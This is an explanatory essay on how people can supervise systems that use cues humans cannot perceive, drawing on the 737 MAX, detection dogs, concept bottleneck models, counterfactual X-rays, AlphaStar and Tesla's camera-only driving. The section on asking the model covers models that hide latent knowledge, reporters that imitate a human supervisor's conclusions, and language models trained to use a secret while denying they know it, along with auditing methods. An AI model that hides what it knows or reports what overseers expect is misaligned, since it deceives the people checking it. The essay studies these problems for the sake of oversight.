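Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, even though the crew knew about the switches. The left vane's reading had jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond, and the crew switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the faulty reading on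 an electrical problem dating from the plane's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the vane. In either case, comparing the two vanes' readings would have exposed the error.

The redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and it cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also made the disagreement warning work on every plane, and American regulators required simulator training before they let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

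In Mahran's terms, the second vane separates a dangerously high angle from a broken vane, which the first vane's reading alone can't do. But when the two vanes disagree, their readings don't show which is wrong, so European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third source, an estimate of the angle calculated from other instruments.

### Detection dogs and their handlers' beliefs

A detection dog can smell traces of drugs or explosives that its handler cannot. The handler sees only the dog's behaviour, such as sitting down or staring at a spot, and has to decide whether it counts as an alert. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* said these responses can be subtle or ambiguous, so they rely on their experience with the particular dog.

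A scent-detection dog can also watch its handler for cues. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but he could answer only when he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, in the IAABC Foundation Journal, recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this but could not stop giving the horse cues himself. If a dog responds to its handler in the same way, its alert may only reflect what the handler already suspects.

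In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer had 18 law enforcement dog teams each search four rooms twice, for a total of 144 searches. They told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that a piece of paper marked a scent's location in two of the rooms. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. The researchers also hid sausages and tennis balls in two rooms to attract the dogs. One room had both the paper and the decoys, and one had neither.

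The handlers reported 225 alerts, with at least one in 123 of the searches. The average number of alerts did not differ significantly between rooms, but their locations did. Handlers reported more alerts at the places marked with paper than at those with hidden food and toys, according to the researchers' account quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*. Lit told UC Davis Health (2011) that such influences might matter as much as the sensitivity of a dog's nose, or more.

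The researchers recorded only what the handlers reported, so the experiment does not show whether the handlers cued their dogs or mistook ordinary behaviour for alerts. Observers who did not know about the markers could have judged the dogs' behaviour from video. The handlers also had no room in which they expected to find nothing, so the experiment cannot measure how far expectation raised the total number of alerts. Nor can it measure how well the teams detect drugs, because it used no real targets. Lit and colleagues deliberately misled the handlers, whereas a handler at work is more often just uncertain.

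The dog-sport blog post *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014) describes another test, in which dogs found real target scents regardless of what their handlers believed. False alerts seemed to increase with the handlers' beliefs, but the increase was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence against Lit's result, since a test can easily be too small to detect a real effect.

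A dog's performance also depends on its handler. *You Are Not My Handler!* tested nine dogs with each of two handlers. The dogs detected significantly more targets with the first handler, and three did not work for the second at all. A test of one team is therefore weak evidence of how the same dog would perform with someone else.

The main safeguard is blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the scents are or whether there are any. In a double-blind test, nobody present knows, so nobody can cue the dog. Some search areas must also be empty, because otherwise a team that always reports an alert will never be wrong about whether a scent is present.

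### What counts as a reliable dog in court

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered what evidence makes a dog reliable enough to justify a search. A police dog called Aldo had alerted to Clayton Harris's truck. The officer found 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. The officer stopped Harris again while he was out on bail. Aldo alerted again, but the officer found nothing of interest.

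Florida's highest court had ruled that the police always needed records of a dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts, as the State of Tennessee's *LET Legal Update Florida v. Harris* explains. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. If a dog fails to alert, officers usually don't search, so they never discover the drugs it missed. If it alerts and they find nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that are no longer there. In a controlled test, the designers know where the drugs are. The Court called controlled testing "the better measure of a dog's reliability", in an excerpt reproduced by Courthouse News.

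The Court accepted Aldo's training as good evidence. He had completed a 120-hour course and a 40-hour refresher, according to the ABA Journal's *Drug dog's sniff was 'up to snuff'*. Courts must still consider all the circumstances, and a defendant can argue that a test was too lax or that the officer cued the dog.

The Court was right that field records are a poor way to check whether a dog's alerts were correct. A hospital that scans only the patients flagged by an ECG network has the same problem, because it won't find the cases the network missed. A certification test has known answers, but the ruling does not require hiding them from the handler, so a dog could pass partly by responding to its handler's cues.

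Controlled tests also don't show how many of the vehicles that dogs sniff in the field contain drugs. If few do, most of a dog's alerts can be false even when the dog does well in tests, as with the ECG network that screened outpatients. A dog may also correctly detect an old trace in a truck that no longer contains drugs. This is still a false alarm for an officer who needs to know what is in the truck, so field records contain information that a certification test does not.

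### What cases show without a comparison group

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The Cruise records are detailed enough to rule out that only lidar could have revealed the trapped woman, but they cannot show how often a car's software misreads a collision or whether remote staff usually help.

Investigators also choose cases because something went wrong. If radar detects a pedestrian in fog and the car brakes, there may be no incident to investigate, even though no human driver would have seen the person. Some failures go unrecorded too, because people can tamper unnoticed with a channel that supervisors cannot perceive.

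Without a comparison, a count of Waymo's violations does not show whether its cars are worse than human drivers. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. That comparison is useful for judging overall safety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lidar, remote staff or any other part of the system.

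For the same reason, a fix can look better than it is. Engineers can replay the recordings from a crash and check that new software would have kept the car still, but they can't learn from that replay how often the new software would leave a car blocking an ambulance after a harmless bump. To find that out, they would have to run both versions on a large and varied set of incidents, including many in which the old software did the right thing.

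## Tests of translating cues into human terms

The pilots of the 737 MAX might have acted sooner if a display had shown them that MCAS was responding to one faulty vane. Neural networks are harder to explain because even their developers often cannot name the cue a network is using. Researchers have tried building models that must base their decisions on named features, generating pictures that show what would change a model's decision, teaching people to recognise the cue, and questioning the model.

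### Deciding from named features

In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores features that people have named in advance, and a second, smaller network calculates the final prediction from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). Radiologists had scored the training images for overall severity and for ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

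A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a clinician can use such a model. Suppose it scores narrowing, bone spurs and calcification from 0 to 3, calculates severity as

0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.1 × calcification,

and reports severe arthritis at 2 or above. For one knee the scores are 2, 3 and 1, so the severity is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.3. The clinician sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The severity falls to 1.1, and the model no longer reports severe arthritis. She only has to know whether the knee has a spur, and not how the network looks for one.

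The restriction had little effect on accuracy in the tests. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, where the named features were 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues made these corrections by replacing the model's scores with those stored in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist, so no clinician took part in the test. They say studies with people are needed to show that a radiologist and a model do better together.

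Named features can also make a model less dependent on shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by its background. The researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different one during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a feature such as black wings, so that feature appeared against many backgrounds during training and the bottleneck models were less likely to associate it with any one of them.

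Knee arthritis suits this method unusually well because radiologists use the same features to grade its severity. Nobody has a similar list for detecting a weak heart from an ECG, so a model restricted to named features would lose information. Developers could let some information bypass the named features, but correcting a feature might then have little effect, because the model could still get the same information through the bypass.

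### Leakage

Scores for named features can carry extra information that people cannot read, even when the model has no separate route for that information. This is called leakage. Suppose a bird model scores "black wings" as 0.91 for most crows and 0.97 for most blackbirds. A person reads both scores as "yes", but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Training both networks together to identify the species encourages leakage, because any useful difference in the scores improves the result.

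With enough features, the names may not matter. Suppose a network summarises a picture as two numbers, a and b, and scores "furry" as a + b and "striped" as a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b, so a second network that receives only the scores still has the whole summary, whatever the features are called. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves more generally that if the full summary is enough to separate the categories, randomly chosen features will very probably be enough too, once their number is roughly proportional to the length of the summary. An accurate model with hundreds of named features may therefore not be using them in the way their names suggest.

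Leakage can make a supervisor's corrections harmful. In one version of the knee model, training gave too little weight to scoring the features correctly, and replacing the model's scores with the correct ones slightly increased its error. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a person's correction contains only the intended information, so it can erase any other information in the score. The paper measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible from the true features. If the true features allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 86%, the other 6 points must come from leaked information.

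One remedy is to round each score to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, so that crows and blackbirds both get a "yes" for black wings. Leakage is still possible, because a network with 112 features could get some of them wrong in a pattern that identifies the species. Training the second network only on the true features removes the incentive to do this. Koh and colleagues found that models trained this way gained the most when all the features were corrected, but without corrections they misidentified about 24% of birds.

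Newer designs restrict how the features can combine. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* limits which features may influence each other and the verdict, and reports that this reduces leakage. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the decision as a tree with a few features at each branch. Random features would have to separate the categories at every branch, which takes many more of them, so leakage is harder but still possible.

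Leakage scores are also easy to misread. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a model's predicted features reveal about the answer than the true features do. Based on one training run each, the standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it bypassed its named features and predicted the answer from the image. A hospital that chose the model with the lowest score would therefore get the one whose named features explain the least about its answers.

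The title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates that not everyone wants to eliminate leakage. If the list of features is incomplete, leaked information may include real evidence that makes the verdict more accurate. But a supervisor who has to check that verdict still has the original problem, because the model depends partly on something they cannot see.

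### Pictures that change the verdict

A counterfactual image is a picture altered just enough to change a model's output. Comparing it with the original can show which features the output depends on, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

The simplest approach is to add a specific feature to an input and see how the model responds. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) does this with chest X-rays. It adds random noise to an X-ray, then uses an image generator trained on chest X-rays to remove the noise while following a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Enough of the original image survives that the patient's anatomy stays mostly the same.

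Two readers, a radiologist and a radiology resident, checked 800 edited images made from 100 normal X-rays and judged 93% realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images supposed to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared less reliably, so the researchers dropped them.

Cooke and colleagues then gave four existing diagnostic models the normal X-rays and the edited versions. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its scores only for the added finding and any others that medically go with it. But adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, affected the score for a hernia. Even in the model with the least sign of shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that a patient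 with one disease is likely to have others.

Some of this effect may come from the generator. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added lung fluid, which is medically plausible, but also in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. A model that raises its score for an enlarged heart when the generator was asked for pneumonia may therefore be right. The hernia result is harder to explain this way, since the readers rarely saw unrequested findings that were medically unrelated. However, the researchers acknowledge that the edits may include subtle changes that people cannot see. Running a normal X-ray through the generator with a prompt for a normal X-ray would help check for this. If the disease scores still rise, the models are responding to traces of the generator.

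The researchers also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. They compared it with a model trained only on real X-rays from the same American collection, testing both on real images.

| Finding and source of the test images | AUC, trained on real images only | AUC, trained on real and edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid, same collection | 0.766 | 0.901 |
| Hernia, same collection | 0.820 | 0.922 |
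| Hernia, Spanish hospital | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Pneumonia, Spanish hospital | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Lung mass, Spanish hospital | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The test images were real, so traces of the generator cannot have produced these gains. But the generator had learned from another large X-ray collection, so the new model may have benefited from that extra data as well as from losing its shortcuts. Every edited image had exactly one added finding, and the new model developed a tendency to miss a disease when another was present.

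RoentMod can only test cues that someone thinks to put in a prompt. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used generators to search for changes that affected a program's verdict. They studied five programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions such as moles. For each program, they trained generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one the program would call benign and one it would call malignant. Two dermatologists examined thousands of these images, comparing the versions without knowing which was which and noting the differences.

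The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But some programs responded to the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, reports that other cues included hair and pinkness of the nearby skin. Pinkness may only reflect the lighting. A clinic that knew this could standardise its lighting or test the program on the same patients under different lamps.

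Comparing two generated versions cancels out some of the generator's side effects. If it always smooths the skin, it will smooth both versions, and the dermatologists won't report a difference. The comparison doesn't correct for a generator that makes some changes more readily than others. It may darken a mole more readily than it redraws a complicated pattern of pigment, even if the program responds to both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that how often the dermatologists report a difference depends partly on the generator and partly on how easily they notice the difference. The counts can help in choosing which cues to test, but they don't rank the cues by importance. Colour is easy to test directly, by changing the colour balance of a real photograph without a generator.

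The smallest change to an image that alters a network's output is often an adversarial one that people can't see, so developers have to avoid such changes to make pictures that people can interpret. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, for example, describes counterfactual photographs of the retina that experts found realistic. The researchers made them with the help of networks trained to resist adversarial changes, so the pictures show what a robust network responds to. If a hospital's ordinary network also relies on faint texture, pictures like these could leave that cue out.

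### Teaching people the cue

If an image contains a cue that people have never learned to use, researchers can try to find it and teach it. Retinal photographs are a good test. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network that predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no difference to look for.

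In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained their own network and visualized what it responded to. Saliency maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc. When the researchers altered photographs so that the network would rate them as more male, thick vessel-like tubes appeared and the edge of the disc became sharper. From these observations they wrote 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "male eyes have more vessel branches".

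Nine of the 14 sex differences held in a set of 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held again in another 400. On average, male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, vessels that covered more of one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc. The differences were small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the ring averaged 0.669 in men and 0.682 in women, while eyes of the same sex typically differed from their average by about 0.054.

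The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after the lesson, each person picked the male eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% correct, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%.

AUC measures how often a classifier would pick the male eye from a random male-female pair, so a score of 66% is comparable to an AUC of 0.66. The researchers' network had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, so people nearly matched it after 15 minutes. They remained far behind stronger networks, which must use information that the lesson did not cover. The best of these reached an AUC of 0.97 after training on about 1.8 million images.

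The study had no group that practised with feedback but did not learn the features, so it is unclear how much the features themselves helped. The tests on new photographs show that male and female eyes differ in these ways, but not that the network relies on the differences. That is enough for a doctor who wants a new diagnostic sign, but an auditor needs to know what the network relies on. A follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, looked for sex differences in patients with eye damage from diabetes and has so far produced hypotheses about where they lie.

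Chess players have learned subtler patterns from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program's internal features for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from weaker ones. They kept the ones that a weaker version of the program could learn and that human games did not already explain well. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind.

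All four grandmasters improved, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. But each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, so a gain of 6 points amounts to about one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practiced the same amount with ordinary puzzles. The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how well the players could anticipate the program. That skill is useful to a supervisor, but it does not help them notice when the program is wrong. For example, someone who learns to read X-rays as a network does could also learn its shortcuts.

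Some of what a network has learned may be hard to teach to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for its strength. Teaching also cannot help with a signal that people don't receive, such as joint torque.

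### Asking the model

Asking a model what it has detected seems simpler than any of these methods. The difficulty is that the model may have latent knowledge, which is information in its internal features that it does not express in its answers. Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the two kinds of reporter they distinguished. A direct translator reports what the model's internal features represent, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to them.

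The robot that plugs in a connector shows why training can produce the wrong reporter. Suppose engineers train a second network, the reporter, to read the robot's internal features and answer "is it latched?" They train it on answers from a supervisor who watches the video.

| What happened | Supervisor's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connector latched | Latched | Latched | Latched |
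| The connector fell out in view of the camera | Not latched | Not latched | Not latched |
| The connector is loose but looks seated | Latched | Not latched | Latched |

Both reporters give the same answer as the supervisor in the first two cases. In the last case the supervisor is wrong, so training penalises the direct translator for its correct answer. Even if the engineers remove every clip that might be mislabelled, both reporters will fit the remaining clips perfectly, so the data will not favour the direct translator.

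Better checks help up to a point. If the supervisor tugs on some connectors after the reporter has answered, the label in the last case becomes "not latched", and a reporter that imitates someone watching the video will get that case wrong. But the reporter could then learn to predict what a person would conclude after a tug. That conclusion can also be wrong, because a connector that survives a tug may still work loose after a month of vibration.

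Experiments since 2021 have mainly used language models, and they show that knowledge missing from a model's answers can often be found inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which models gave wrong answers, but a simple classifier trained on the models' internal features could still recover the right ones. *MechELK* (2026) reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. To rely on such a method, a supervisor would also need to know how often it reports knowledge that a model does not have.

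Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether an auditor could uncover something that a model denied knowing. They trained three families of models to use a secret without admitting they knew it. One, for instance, replied as if it knew the user was a woman, but said it did not know the user's gender. The auditor, another language model, tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply and let it continue, which often made it reveal what it would not say when asked directly.

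These successes are encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and could check the results, and the hard case for a supervisor is when nobody can. The secrets were also facts that are easy to put into words, such as a user's gender. A robot's internal features may represent a pattern of torque that has no name, and a truthful report of it might be meaningless to the person who asked.

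Some newer methods try to overcome the limits of the available labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives the model information during training about how well informed each answer's evaluator is, then prompts it after training for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model to generalize correctly from the evaluators it has seen to one that does not exist. *Split Personality Training* adds a second persona that has access to the model's internal features and learns to report on them. Its trainers still have to judge whether the reports are true.

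### Better decisions or more confidence

None of these experiments directly tested whether a translated cue helps people decide when to accept or overrule a model's verdict. The bottleneck corrections came from stored labels, and the auditor of the secretive models was a program. People did improve in the retina and chess studies, but at doing the machine's task themselves.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to this question in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, using more ordinary explanations. They asked 623 members of the public to say whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from a model, which was right about 10 and wrong about 2. People saw either the model's verdict and confidence alone, or its verdict with a heat map, similar pictures, or an explanation written by a language model.

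| Change in accuracy with advice, in percentage points | Verdict alone | Heat map | Similar pictures | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the model was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the best overall results only because the diagnostic model was usually right. They made people more likely to follow its verdict whether it was right or wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the explanations would have done worse than the verdict alone once accuracy fell below about 58%. The language model wrote reasons for whatever verdict it received, so when the verdict was wrong, it described ordinary moles as if they had signs of melanoma.

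The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without advice, and advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. The verdict alone helped them most and the written explanation least, though this difference could be due to chance. Yet their confidence rose significantly only with the heat maps and the written explanations. Wrong advice reduced the doctors' accuracy only slightly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. Another possible reason is that few of their answers were correct without advice.

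*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* similarly found that explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence without making their diagnoses more accurate than the model's verdict alone had. In the study by Xu and colleagues, though, written explanations made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without advice. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can ask for a second opinion. Among the public, however, written explanations had the opposite effect when the model was wrong.

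More people also followed the model's verdict when they saw it before making their own judgement. This was true of every photograph, including those the model got wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Doctors can do this with a photograph of a mole, but not with an ECG whose abnormalities only the network can detect.

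## Tests of restricting what the agent may sense

Engineers can stop an agent from using a cue that people cannot perceive, instead of trying to explain the cue. A robot that works only from video has no torque readings to act on, so any cue it uses must be in images that its supervisor can also examine. The supervisor may still miss the cue when examining them.

In the connector example, a robot without torque sensing can no longer push quickly, feel for the latch and stop only when it has caught. Quick pushes then latch 40% of the time whatever the robot does next, so a supervisor who has learned that rate will value them correctly on average. But the most the robot can earn per connector falls from 8.2 to 7. Restriction also does not help a supervisor who is too optimistic about the simple quick push, because that policy never used torque.

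Engineers can remove a whole sensor channel, as a carmaker does by leaving out radar, or degrade it by blurring, cropping or lowering its resolution. They can also leave the input alone and train the model to ignore a feature, such as a patient's race. It is much harder to check that a model ignores race than that a car has no radar, because the information about race still enters the model.

### Masking and cropping chest X-rays

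Sutariya and Petersen tested whether three ways of preparing X-rays would reduce the information about race in a diagnostic network's features. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle containing the lungs, which avoids creating an artificial outline that a network could use. CLAHE keeps the whole image but adjusts the contrast separately in each of many small tiles, which changes the mix of greys that Burns and colleagues had linked to race.

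They trained each version five times on MIMIC-CXR, then tested it on new images from the same hospital and on 51,627 images from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. The table gives average AUCs.

| Preparation | Race, same hospital | Race, other hospital | Diagnosis, same hospital | Diagnosis, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
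| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen favour cropping because it made race harder to predict at the other hospital and barely affected diagnosis. The evidence is thin. Cropping made no difference at the first hospital, and the classifier that predicted race was trained only on that hospital's images. Its lower score at the other hospital may therefore mean that it generalised badly, rather than that the features contained less information.

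Encoding less information about race did not clearly make diagnosis fairer either. At the other hospital, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 with no preparation, 0.068 with cropping and 0.079 with masking. The difference was largest with masking, although race was hardest to predict from the features obtained with masking.

Race remained predictable at better than chance after every method. This is unsurprising, since Gichoya and colleagues had found information about race at many levels of detail and in most parts of the image. Cropping the edges of an image works best on a cue located there, such as a side marker.

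### Training a model to ignore race, sex and age

A network can learn to discard information, such as a patient's race when it makes a diagnosis from an X-ray. One part of the network turns the X-ray into features, and another learns to predict the patient's race from them. Training adjusts the first part so that its features support the correct diagnosis but make the race prediction fail.

Removing all information about a patient's group can make the diagnosis less accurate. Suppose a disease affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B. A perfect diagnosis would predict a patient's group with an AUC of 0.6, so a model would have to make mistakes to remove all information about the group. A variant of the method avoids this by removing group information only among patients with the same diagnosis.

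In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared both versions with ordinary training and three other corrective methods. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between patient groups. In ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart, the rate differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUC.

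The correction sometimes had a drawback. Among models that identified X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely a model's scores match the true probabilities. A score of 20% might then be accurate for one group and too low for another.

Fairness at the first hospital also did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair on outside data, and in three more the positive relationship was weak. AUC carried over much more consistently. One model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate there, but on MIMIC-CXR the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

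These results still offer some support for restriction, because the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A developer might therefore do better to choose the model that encodes the least of this information than the one that is fairest on familiar data. But some other difference between the models may explain both the low encoding and the fairness. Lotfinia and colleagues mention a more direct approach by Brown and colleagues, who train models on several tasks at once to assess whether a shortcut contributes to differences between groups.

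Where groups differ only in their error rates at a shared threshold, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining the model.

### AlphaStar with and without a camera

In an older test, DeepMind restricted what AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, could see. The game's map is much larger than the screen. Human players see an overview of the whole map, but have to keep moving the main view to follow events in detail.

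The first version of AlphaStar received a list of every unit its side could see anywhere on the map. Enemy units that none of its own units could see stayed hidden, as they do for any player. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera and received only what was on screen. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the early results, and DeepMind published the final version's results in October 2019.

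| Version | View | Training after imitating human games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches against professionals, 2018 | All visible units at once | Up to 14 days | Beat TLO 5–0 and MaNa 5–0 |
| Exhibition game, January 2019 | Movable camera | 7 days | Lost to MaNa |
| Final version, October 2019 | Movable camera | 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

One defeat after ten wins is very weak evidence that the wider view had made the difference. MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times, and the new version was a prototype with only a week of training. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as one trained alongside it with the wider view. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), MaNa won by scouting carefully and building an army that overpowered the type of unit AlphaStar used most. AlphaStar's strategy may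 therefore have mattered more than its view.

DeepMind changed much besides the camera in the final version, so that version's success does not rule out that the camera restriction weakened its play. DeepMind also limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds, trained it to play all three of the game's races instead of one, and redesigned its training. The program played on the public server, where the matchmaking system chose its opponents.

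*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of the camera view. It tested networks that had only imitated human games. They beat a computer opponent built into the game 96% of the time without the camera restriction and 87% with it, so the share of games they failed to win roughly tripled. DeepMind's internal ratings suggest that further training may close most of this gap.

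An agent can also learn from information that it will not have when it acts. When DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a separate part of the program estimated the chance of winning and could see the opponent's side of the game. The part that chose the moves never received that information, and the finished program did not need the estimator. In a simplified test, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% when the estimator saw only the agent's side. Engineers could use torque readings to score a robot's practice runs while the robot acts only on video.

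### Cars that drive by camera

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, watching the road and taking over if necessary. In 2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras. This brought what the car senses closer to what the driver can see, since both depend on visible light, but Tesla did not give oversight as its reason.

*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article that AI generated from public information, reports that Elon Musk argues that conflicting sensor data confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is a greater risk than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla also fitted its own high-resolution radar to some cars, then dropped it, saying it added more noise than useful signal.

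This argument has some merit. When the two angle-of-attack vanes on a 737 MAX disagree, their readings do not show which one is wrong, and a car that braked for every stray radar echo would endanger the traffic behind it. Extra information can also make a learned policy worse, as Dogan and colleagues found when they added contact forces to a simulated robot's numerical inputs. But removing a sensor does not remove the uncertainty. If radar detects a lorry where the camera shows only glare, the disagreement is a warning that a car without radar would not receive.

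Most large Chinese carmakers combine several kinds of sensor and use lidar as a backup. Experts at lidar companies argue that extreme conditions are rare across the industry but still matter to the drivers who meet them. These companies have a commercial interest in lidar, as Tesla does in its camera system. Cost is becoming a weaker objection to lidar, since Chinese cars priced at around 100,000 yuan now have it.

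快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) relays Electrek's report that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He later wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained at the time that no satisfactory radar was available.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's FSD in poor visibility since October 2024. It has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. In crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle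 ahead or never detected one.

The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect the impairment and warn the driver. A system with only cameras has to recognise that its view is poor from the same images that glare or dust has degraded. If haze makes images of an empty road indistinguishable from images of a road with a stopped car, then by Mahran's lemma the software must treat the two alike. It can still warn the driver of the haze, but only if it recognises the haze in time. Radar could detect an object that the cameras missed.

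Tesla began developing an update to its warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

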